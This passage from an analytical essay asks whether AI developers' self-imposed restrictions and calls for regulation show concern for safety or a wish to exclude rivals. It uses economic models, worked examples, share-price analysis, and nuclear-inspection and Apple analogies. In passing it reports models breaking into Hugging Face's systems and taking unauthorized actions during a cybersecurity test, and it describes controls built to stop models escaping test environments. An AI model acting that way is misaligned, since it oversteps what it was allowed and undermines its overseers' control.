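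People who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it want different wording, so outsiders can look for clues in the text. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) points out that Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would support only a ban on selling. The American Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gas, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Yandle's clues to a commercial interest include rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing companies.

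A company can profit from a restriction that also limits its own business, so those limits alone don't show that it made a sacrifice. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl limited logging in the American Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while the rules kept loggers off more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices soared, and the company's profit for one quarter rose by 81% from a year earlier.

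Yandle's original bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but an AI developer can play both roles, and the same lobbyist can speak for both. Yandle noticed something similar in climate politics, where American corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a way to reduce global warming.

### Strict conduct as an investment in a law

A company may do better by obeying a rule before anyone requires it to than by only supporting the rule. Economists call obeying early *overcompliance*. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, shows how a company with no concern for the environment could profit from it.

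In the model, two companies can each use a dirty technology or a clean but more expensive one. The first company is better at using the clean technology. Both companies know how much the clean technology costs, but the government doesn't. The government wants to do what is best for society, so it would require the clean technology only if the cost were low. At first, it is too pessimistic about the cost to require it.

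In the earlier example, suppose the dirty technology does 90 units of harm a year. In the low-cost case, the clean technology adds 2 to the leader's cost and 5 to the rival's. Requiring it reduces the companies' profits and their customers' benefits by 83 in total, so the rule is worthwhile. In the high-cost case, the clean technology adds 2.5 and 5.5, the total loss is 95, and the rule does more harm than good.

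The leader would gain 6.8 a year from the rule if costs are low and 3.4 if they are high. It would therefore tell the government that costs are low either way, so its statement alone gives the government no reason to believe it. To be believed, the leader has to adopt the clean technology for a year while its rival keeps using the dirty one. Doing so would lose it 24.9 if costs are low and 30.6 if they are high.

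If the government responds with a rule that lasts six years, early compliance pays only in the low-cost case:

| | Lost in the year of early compliance | Gained over six years of the rule | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost case | 24.9 | 40.7 | +15.8 |
| High-cost case | 30.6 | 20.2 | −10.4 |

The government can therefore conclude that costs are low and impose the rule. This is a separating outcome, meaning that the government can tell low costs from high ones, but it can't infer the leader's motive. An observer would be wrong to attribute the leader's sacrifice to conscience, even though the sacrifice is real.

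Whether early compliance pays depends on how long the company expects to benefit. It never pays if that period is shorter than about 3.7 years. If the period is longer than about 9.1 years, early compliance would pay even in the high-cost case, provided the government always responded with a rule. Denicolò shows that in such circumstances companies with high costs may imitate those with low costs, and the government may then impose rules that do more harm than good.

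Denicolò also considers a company that has no cost advantage but faces a possible new competitor. The newcomer can recover the cost of entering the market only if the government doesn't regulate. The established company may then comply early just to bring about a rule that keeps the newcomer out. This case is probably closer to the worry about AI, where critics often fear more for start-ups and small developers than for the other large developers.

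Denicolò's real examples include the oil company Arco. In 1992, California's air-quality regulator introduced gasoline rules likely to make refining considerably more expensive. The industry's association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest company, supported them.

Companies also overcomply to please customers or to persuade the government that it needn't regulate. According to 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”*, the economists Tom Lyon and John Maxwell found that a company that visibly regulates itself makes new rules less likely, but also reveals that it can comply cheaply, which invites strict enforcement if the rules come anyway. Denicolò suggests that lobbying can distinguish the motives, since a company that wants to burden its rivals may lobby for regulation, while one that wants to prevent regulation won't.

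That distinction is less useful for judging whether a developer is sincere, because a sincere developer would also follow strict rules and lobby to extend them. How the developer behaves if the law fails may be more revealing. In Denicolò's model, the company goes back to the dirty technology as soon as it has no prospect of a rule. The hope of a rule is a weaker explanation for a developer that keeps its costly practices for years after legislators have lost interest, although the developer might still be hoping for a friendlier legislature.

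### Limits on customers and limits for everyone

The Fable restriction applied only to Anthropic's own customers. Such a limit denies rivals one model, but they can switch to another supplier if a good one exists. The developer may then lose sales, and the safety benefit shrinks if the work goes ahead with a different model.

A law can reach companies that never bought anything from the developer, and customers can't escape it by switching suppliers. The competitive gain *C* may therefore be much larger than under a private restriction, and the lost sales in *K* smaller. The safety benefit *S* is also larger for the same reason. A sincere developer and one trying to exclude competitors will both often prefer a law to a private restriction, so a preference for legislation is poor evidence of either motive.

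A law that a developer asked for is less suspicious in two ways than a restriction it imposes itself. The law normally binds the developer too, whereas the Fable restriction left Anthropic free to use its own model. The developer also doesn't write the final text, so rivals and the public have a chance to object. How much that helps depends on whether legislators can judge the details without relying on the developer's account of the danger.

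### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for such a law on 30 November 2026. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, though it rejects a complete pause. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what Amodei wants the law to contain:

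- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop its successors.
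- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary restraint fails if even one company refuses to take part. Alongside the proposals, he calls for strict controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another.

Risk assessments and testing would probably cost least for companies that already do them, including Anthropic, so they resemble Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless product standard. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic from imitators at little cost to itself. A government power to block internal training is harder to explain as a plan to exclude rivals, because it would let officials stop Anthropic's most valuable work.

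How a waiting period affects competition depends on which models it covers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. If the wait applied to any model much better than the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader would keep its lead. If it applied only to models much better than anything else in the industry, the leader would wait while the others caught up. A leading developer that wanted to shut out competitors would much prefer the first version. One sincerely concerned about safety might choose it too, because followers can also build dangerous systems, but it would have less reason to oppose the second.

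### Regulatory capture and other criticisms

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI also reports. The term means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Yandle's 1999 article explains how economists refined the idea. George Stigler pointed out that many groups compete to capture a regulator, so a good theory has to predict which of them will succeed. Sam Peltzman added that none gets everything it wants, because officials have to satisfy voters and other groups too. A charge of capture is therefore more useful if it specifies which group gains and which provision benefits it.

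Sacks had made a different argument in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. The question is fair because a company can always delay its own models. Amodei answers that a delay by one company leaves the public exposed to the others. Rivals that tried to agree on a joint pause might also break competition law. Still, a company that took the danger seriously could do some things alone, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun to do so.

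Other leading developers have supported a slowdown, but this is weaker evidence against a plot by Anthropic than it first appears. Companies rarely campaign for a law that mainly harms them, so these developers may expect to benefit too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all appealed for strict limits on the same day around the start of December.

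But their agreement doesn't rule out exclusion, because they may be excluding smaller companies. Salop and Scheffman found that a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can increase a whole industry's profits if newcomers find it hard to enter and customers are slow to cut their purchases. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to secure their position and "block new competitors". Small developers' views on the same rules would be more informative than OpenAI's.

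The communication scholar Dave Karpf criticized Amodei's first essay more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", Karpf writes, because they would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself and wants the government to make more use of existing law, for example by holding companies liable for harm.

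The November essay partly answers this. The tests it proposes would be compulsory, the government could block models, and Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The essay doesn't answer the complaint about who benefits, and a company that asks for regulation still strongly influences which kinds of regulation legislators consider.

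Critics on the other side think Anthropic has asked for too little. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that officials would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. In June, Anthropic had proposed stricter rules, including a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety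 bill after a safety backlash*.

The leaked draft is awkward for Anthropic's defenders, but it also fits badly with a theory of raising rivals' costs, because lenient audits and weak powers to block models would burden rivals very little. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after a hostile government targeted it. That is a commercial motive, and it can weaken a safety law without excluding any competitor. The November principles bring back licensed evaluators and a power to block models, though Amodei also asks for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. A revised bill would show how much of the October draft survives.

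Dean Ball saw the Fable episode damage trust. Such damage hurts joint safety work more when developers ask for a law, because the law can't pass unless competitors and legislators cooperate. A rival that believes a proposal is aimed at it will oppose even the parts that would make everyone safer.

### Whether a profitable rule can be right

None of this shows that Amodei's proposals are bad. In the numerical example, the rule reduces profits and customers' benefits by a total of 83, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than 83 units of harm. The leader gains 6.8 whether or not it does. That gain gives the public a reason to check the leader's claims about the harm, but it can't settle whether the harm is large. Denicolò's model is a stronger example, because in its separating outcome the government imposes a good rule thanks to a company that wanted only to hurt its competitor.

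Careful companies also gain from safety rules for a harmless reason. A company that already tests its models will spend less to meet a testing requirement than a careless company will. Almost any effective safety rule will therefore raise careless rivals' costs by more, and a legislature that rejected every such rule would have few left. Amodei is open in his essay about using competition in this way. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to adopt them.

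This defense works better for rules that reward careful conduct than for rules that favor large companies, such as a fixed reporting requirement that a careful start-up can't afford. Yandle's advice to look at the details applies here, because exempting small, low-risk developers would remove much of the large companies' advantage while keeping most of the protection.

People without a frontier model to sell can also help by judging the danger themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic "absolutely right to issue a warning" and says the company has understated the risks. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate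 AI*, Noah (2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be left to design it, which seems the most sensible position on motive.

### Measuring a mixed motive

Karpf describes Amodei as someone who is really concerned about safety but puts business first. That description probably fits many people who run AI companies, so asking how much a developer values safety is more useful than asking whether it values safety at all.

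We can learn very little about *S* from a company's support for a profitable law. In the example, complying with the rule would cost the leader 24.9 (*K*) if its rival's costs did not rise. The rise in the rival's costs is worth 31.7 (*C*) to the leader. Since *C* alone is greater than *K*, the leader supports the law even if *S* is zero.

Legislators could learn more by changing the law so that it keeps the safety benefit but reduces the competitive gain. They might require the leader to share its compliance technology, which would cut the rival's extra cost from 5 to 2. Or they might set up a public fund that pays the rival's whole cost.

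| Version of the law | Rival's extra cost | Leader's profit | What the leader's support reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first proposed | 5 | 106.8 | Nothing about *S* |
| Leader shares its technology | 2 | 87.1 | *S* is above 12.9 |
| Public fund pays the rival's cost | 0 | 75.1 | *S* is above 24.9 |

The last version turns the but-for test into an actual choice. The rival follows the rule, but the leader gets no advantage, so only a sincere developer would support this version. A leader that values the safety benefit at 20 would accept the sharing requirement and oppose the fund. It would fail the but-for test even though it cares about safety.

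Nobody knows these figures for real companies, and a developer may have other reasons to oppose an amendment, such as a fear that sharing its security methods would help attackers. Its support also counts only if it could affect the outcome. A chief executive takes a risk by lobbying for an amendment before a close vote, but not by praising one that has no chance of passing.

Anthropic already does something that resembles the second version of the law. Amodei writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once a developer publishes them, and each technique Anthropic publishes makes it cheaper for rivals to meet a strict standard. A developer trying to exclude rivals would rather keep such techniques secret. But publication lowers only the cost of working out how to comply. Rivals would still have to pay for security and staff and lose money to delays, which may well make up the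 larger part of the cost.

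## Applying the restriction to oneself

A developer that publishes its safety techniques gives up a little of the advantage a restriction brings. It gives up much more through *self-application*, which means obeying the restriction it places on others. Under self-application, an Anthropic engineer who asked Fable about distributed training would get an answer from Opus 5, as customers do.

A developer can apply a restriction to itself to different degrees. It can accept the *same rule* as everyone else, for as long as they must follow it. It can accept a *weaker version*, such as a ban on letting the model run whole research projects, while its engineers still use the model to write training code. It can accept a *delay* before using the model as it likes. Or it can keep using the model and give rivals *equal access*, which removes the double standard by lifting the restriction on them.

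The same rule may restrict the developer far less than it restricts others. A company that designs no chips gives up nothing by forbidding itself to use a model for chip design. A developer's decision to follow its own rule is therefore informative only when the rule stops it from doing something it badly wants to do. Anthropic clearly wants to do AI research that badly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In the worked example about giving up research, the developer would therefore give up a large gain, which a developer trying to exclude others would be reluctant to do.

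### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai wanted more from Anthropic than obedience to its own rule. In June, Howard (2026) proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A strong model speeds up research on frontier AI.
2. The danger is that the frontier, meaning the most capable model anywhere, moves forward too fast.
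3. A company moves the frontier only by building something better than today's best model.
4. The company that owns today's best model is closest to doing this, and using the model gets it there sooner.
5. If that company wants to slow the frontier, it should stop using the model for frontier research. It can let others use it, because they are still catching up.

Howard added that this would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power, and that Anthropic had chosen the opposite.

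Howard doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement and would rather "open it up and democratize it". This doesn't undermine the argument, which is about what people who do want a slowdown should do if they have the best model. Anthropic can hardly dispute the argument's first step, since the company gave the same reason for the restriction.

Howard's last step is the weak one. He wrote that "by definition" the frontier would not advance, but a rival that uses the best model for its research may later build a better one. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, and its only rival's best model scores 93. Each company's score rises by 6 points a quarter if its researchers use the strongest model in existence, and by 4 if they use a weaker one.

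| Who may use the strongest model for frontier research | Leader's score after a year | Rival's score after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 124 | 109 |
| Both | 124 | 117 |
| Neither | 116 | 109 |
| Only the rival (Howard's rule) | 116 | 117 |

The frontier reaches 124 whether or not the rival has access, so a restriction that binds only the rival doesn't slow it in this example. Barring the leader does slow it, and Howard is right about whose research matters most. But under Howard's rule the frontier still rises from 100 to 117, because the rival overtakes the leader in the fourth quarter. The rival would then have to stop using its own new model, and the old leader could start.

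If neither company uses the strongest model, the frontier ends at 116. A developer that wants a slowdown can therefore get one by following the same rule as its customers, without opening the model to anyone. The case for opening it has to rest on the balance of power, which is a separate concern.

The example assumes that the leader keeps trying just as hard. In practice a company might not spend billions on the best model if only its competitors could do research with it. It might aim for second place, which would slow progress at the frontier further. It might also keep its best model secret and let an older one rank first, since public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test.

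### Whether the leader is more careful

Anthropic's defenders can reject the second step. They think that the danger depends on who reaches a given level of capability, and that a careful company should get there before a careless one.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a paragraph of Amodei's November essay. The commenter RogerDearnaley used that paragraph to make this case with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only about 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, because a competitor would develop the technology instead.

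The bet improves if stopping might persuade the others to stop too. If a joint stop had a 95% chance of going well (a figure assumed here, not the commenter's), and *q* were the probability that the others followed, stopping would be better when

0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

which requires *q* to be above about 57%. People who accept the same estimates of danger can therefore still disagree about unilateral restraint, depending on how far they expect competitors to follow an example.

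If a model becomes dangerous in careless hands at a score of 115, the earlier table shows both companies passing that point under Howard's rule, but only the leader passing it when the leader has exclusive use. Anthropic's stated worry about careless developers is of this kind. But if the same restriction applies to both companies, the rival still stays at 109 and the leader reaches only 116. Concern about careless rivals therefore justifies denying them the model, but doesn't by itself justify the leader's own unlimited use.

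In the November essay, Amodei calls fully automated self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised "for any AI company", including the leader. A company that believes this has a reason to limit itself, no matter how careful it is.

The larger difficulty is that any developer can claim to be the careful one. A developer using the restriction to exclude competitors would give the same 80% and 60%, so outsiders can't rely on the claim unless someone else can check it, for instance through evaluators embedded in the company. The reply also justifies only staying ahead, not keeping the whole lead. A company that is three months ahead can give up some of that time and still be first.

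### Equal access to internal models

A proposal called *internal model transparency* would require any company that uses a model internally to also serve it to researchers at other AI companies.

The proposal aims to reduce what companies gain from automating their own research. Today a company with an excellent coding model can use it to build a better science model than a competitor with weaker coding tools. Under the proposal, the competitor would have the same coding model and might build the better science model if it had better scientific data. A company could also wait for a rival to build a model that is good at AI research instead of building one itself.

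Howard's rule slows the leader directly. Equal access does not slow the frontier until companies respond by investing less, as the second row of the table shows. They might not cut investment much, because they also earn a lot from selling coding models to ordinary customers. In the short term, progress could speed up as companies that had fallen behind rejoined the race. A slowdown is also harder to agree on among many companies than among few.

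Equal access would itself have a safety benefit, since researchers elsewhere could test models that today only their makers can examine. Inspectors would only have to check that other companies can use the model, not decide whether it is dangerous. That check could still be difficult, because a company could secretly give its rivals weakened answers, as Anthropic first planned to do with Fable. It could also set a price that nobody would pay. The rule would need to limit both practices and define which companies count as AI developers.

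Accepting equal access is evidence of a company's motive only if the company is ahead, because a leader that accepts gives up a real advantage. A company that is behind would gladly accept, whatever its motive, since it would receive more than it gave. Outsiders can learn little from a leader's refusal, because the leader might be protecting its lead or might distrust the companies that would get the model.

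### Training pauses after incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each temporarily limited their own work without placing a matching limit on others. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies now seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

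Both companies used the time to build new controls. OpenAI's monitoring was to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and pause the model automatically if they could not resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment.

These pauses are weak evidence about motive, because almost any company would stop for a while after its models had attacked someone else's computers. It would have engineering faults to fix, possible lawsuits to worry about and, in these two cases, a stock market listing to prepare. Sincere and excluding developers would probably both have paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A pause is more informative when a company takes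 it under conditions announced in advance than when it acts under pressure, because the company has to accept those conditions before it knows how much it will give up.

### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

In his 30 November essay proposing new legislation, Amodei also listed things Anthropic was already doing and called them "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". There were several delays, which some of the coverage treated as one.

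The largest restriction Anthropic placed on itself was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

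Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling both "costly delays".

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing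 clusters to guard against theft.

Outsiders can't see what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now move its time and computing power to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company gave up little by delaying. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That risk is a real deterrent, because hundreds of employees presumably know the training schedule, but it deters an outright lie better than a generous description of a gap that would have happened anyway. RogerDearnaley added that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of its own safety problems, and a leading company doesn't lose any of its lead when a competitor happens to be delayed equally.

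The staff moves are harder to explain as a gap in the schedule, because Anthropic described the first of them as indefinite and the staff would know if it quietly reversed them. Some of their work still has commercial value. Every developer wants to stop rivals from stealing its weights, so a developer whose aim was to exclude rivals would also invest in security. Work on alignment and monitoring protects the business less directly, so it is better evidence of concern about safety.

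Anthropic also had more reason than usual to want outsiders to believe it. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, which made new legislation more likely. Anthropic would therefore have to make a larger sacrifice than usual to prove it was sincere.

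### The 14-day wait

Only one of the November steps resembles the Fable restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and "a first small step" toward the legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that the essay proposes, and said Anthropic might lengthen the 14-day period.

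Fourteen days of waiting does not cost 14 days of progress, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Length of the wait | Setback if the new model makes research 20% faster | Setback if it doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
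| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

For an ordinary improvement, Anthropic loses a couple of days per model to the trial. Even that estimate may be too high if the company would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway. A developer that wants to exclude others would probably accept such a small loss for good publicity, but 90 days with a much stronger model could use up half of a three-month lead.

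The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short on safety grounds. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that a system nobody could stop is six generations of Claude away, and calculates that the waits would then delay it by less than three months in total. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

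A company might be reluctant to wait 60 days alone, and might prefer legislation, whether or not its motive is safety. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that it at least stops a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The shorter wait also lets the company find out what waiting disrupts before it asks legislators to require it, which is a sensible reason for a trial.

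The comparison with customers is less flattering to Anthropic. Its limit on what they can do with Fable lasts as long as it chooses, while its limit on itself ends after two weeks, probably before most customers can use the model at all. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities, and the second decision has no obvious answer. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and better filtering can make the next model more capable.

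### The rise in Anthropic's shares

A costly sacrifice would normally lower a company's share price. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher after the announcement, and AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) gives the gain at the close as 15.9%.

Investors care mainly about profit, and so does a developer that uses a restriction to exclude competitors. If the announcement itself raised the company's value, a developer with no concern for safety would also have had reason to make it, so outsiders could learn little about motive from it. The value might have risen because investors thought that the delay would cost the company little, that a reputation for caution would win customers, or that the proposed law would hold competitors back.

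But other things could explain much of the rise. AI shares in general were recovering from a sharp fall. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reports gains of almost 9% for CoreWeave and almost 8% for Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 7.35% after an analyst's favorable report on its newest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own shares had already jumped 10.98% in the previous session, on Friday 27 November. Nobody outside had read the essay by then.

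A Chinese financial report, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), linked Monday's rise to a rumor that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations and to an analyst's forecast that its annualized revenue would grow about 10% in the month from $81 billion. It didn't mention the delay. Rumors had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic's models had found ways to defeat encryption, and the company published its research on the subject at about the same time as the essay.

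Economists usually estimate the effect of an announcement with an *event study*, which subtracts the change expected from the market's movement that day from the share's actual change. On the Friday, Anthropic's shares rose 4.75 times as much as the Nasdaq index, which gained 2.31%. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% on the Monday, so the same ratio predicts a gain of about 6.9% and leaves 9 percentage points of the actual gain unexplained. Using CoreWeave or Nebius for the comparison instead leaves 7 or 8 points. That remainder combines any effects of the delay, the revenue rumor and the encryption research. These figures are rough guesses because the shares had traded only since 19 November, and seven sessions in a turbulent month are too few to establish how a share normally behaves.

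The timing of the gains is another clue. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, when investors could already read the essay, and gained nearly as much again before the close. Investors may have needed a few hours to digest a long document, but they usually react faster to a delay they can understand from the headline.

The price could also have risen because investors were relieved. Those who had heard alarming rumors all weekend learned on Monday that there had been no incident and that the delay was six weeks, not the six months it might have been. Their relief would raise the price even if a six-week delay was expensive.

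Anthropic's motive has to be judged by the reaction it expected when it made the decision. Its shares had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before, and managers who feared another fall would have seen a delay as a serious risk. But managers may equally have expected investors to approve. The rise in the share price makes it hard to argue that the announcement hurt shareholders, but it doesn't show which reaction Anthropic expected. It may matter more for judging later announcements. Other companies have now seen a developer announce a delay and gain about $190 billion in market value the same day, so the next delay will be weaker evidence of sacrifice.

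### The American offer of nuclear inspections

Governments faced the same complaint about double standards when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required the other members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civil nuclear plants. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries objected that inspections would cost their companies money and might expose industrial secrets, while their American competitors would escape both.

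On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct national security significance. He said the country was not asking others to accept safeguards it would refuse itself. Britain made a similar offer within days.

The offer became binding in December 1980, a decade after the treaty entered into force, under an agreement the United States and the IAEA had signed in 1977. The United States then gave the agency a list of more than 200 eligible installations to choose from. The IAEA started with two power reactors, in Oregon and California, and a fuel factory in Washington State. It has inspected only a small fraction of the list. In recent years its routine inspections have covered a single facility, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

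The IAEA had good reason to inspect so few American facilities. It has a limited budget, and its inspectors look for signs that a country is secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons, which is hardly worth checking in a country that openly makes them. But as a result, the United States accepted a much lighter burden than West Germany or Japan, where inspections covered the whole civil industry, even though the wording was nearly the same for everyone.

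The offer still showed that American officials did not expect inspections to do much commercial harm, which was a disputed question. If they had believed that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, they would have been foolish to expose more than 200 of their own installations to them. Few inspections were needed to show this, because the agency chose which installations to inspect and an American company could not be sure that its plant would not be chosen. However, the offer was weaker evidence because the United States drew up the list and could remove installations from it.

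The offer did not reduce the larger inequality, since the United States kept its weapons and inspections could not affect them. An AI developer could make a similar offer by letting outsiders inspect any internal project except those it classed as sensitive. This would help to show that inspection is bearable, but it would not answer the objection that the developer is using its strongest model for research that others are not allowed to do, especially if that research is classed as sensitive.

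### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's rules on tracking show how a company can follow its own rule and still escape most of its effect. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Advertisers pay more to reach people whose habits they know, so every refusal costs an app's publisher money. The rule does protect privacy, as Apple said, but Apple also sells advertising, in its App Store and elsewhere, and competes with some of the companies that have to ask for permission.

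Apple could say that it followed the rule because of how it had defined tracking. The definition covers combining a user's data with data from other companies. Apple can personalize advertising using what people do across its own store, apps and devices, which isn't tracking in this sense. It asks permission for that on a separate screen.

Competition authorities in three countries objected to how Apple's tracking rule worked, but none objected to protecting privacy as such. The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for its conduct between April 2021 and July 2023. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so publishers also had to show their own consent screen. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to prevent it. The authority found that this harmed smaller publishers most, because they depend more on data from other companies. It did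 not tell Apple how to redesign the prompt.

Italy's authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple had imposed the double request on app developers and that a single step could have protected users equally well. Apple said it would appeal.

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, focused on whether Apple applied its tracking restriction to itself. In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, it objected that Apple's definition of tracking left out Apple's own use of data across its services. It also found that users of other companies' apps could face up to four consent screens in a row, compared with at most two for Apple's apps, and that Apple's wording encouraged people to accept its own data use and refuse other companies'. In December 2025, the authority began asking publishers and advertisers about changes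 Apple had offered, including neutral prompts with closely matching wording and design for Apple's apps and other companies' apps.

A company that cared only about privacy would have little reason to make its own screen more inviting than its competitors'. Such details are better evidence of a wish to exclude competitors than the prompt itself, because they add to the competitive gain and do nothing for users. Apple's offer in Germany would remove some of that gain and keep the protection, which a sincere company should be willing to do. But Apple made the offer while facing a possible ban on its existing design, so the offer is weaker evidence of motive than a neutral prompt would have been in 2021, when Apple was free to choose.

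## Review by outsiders

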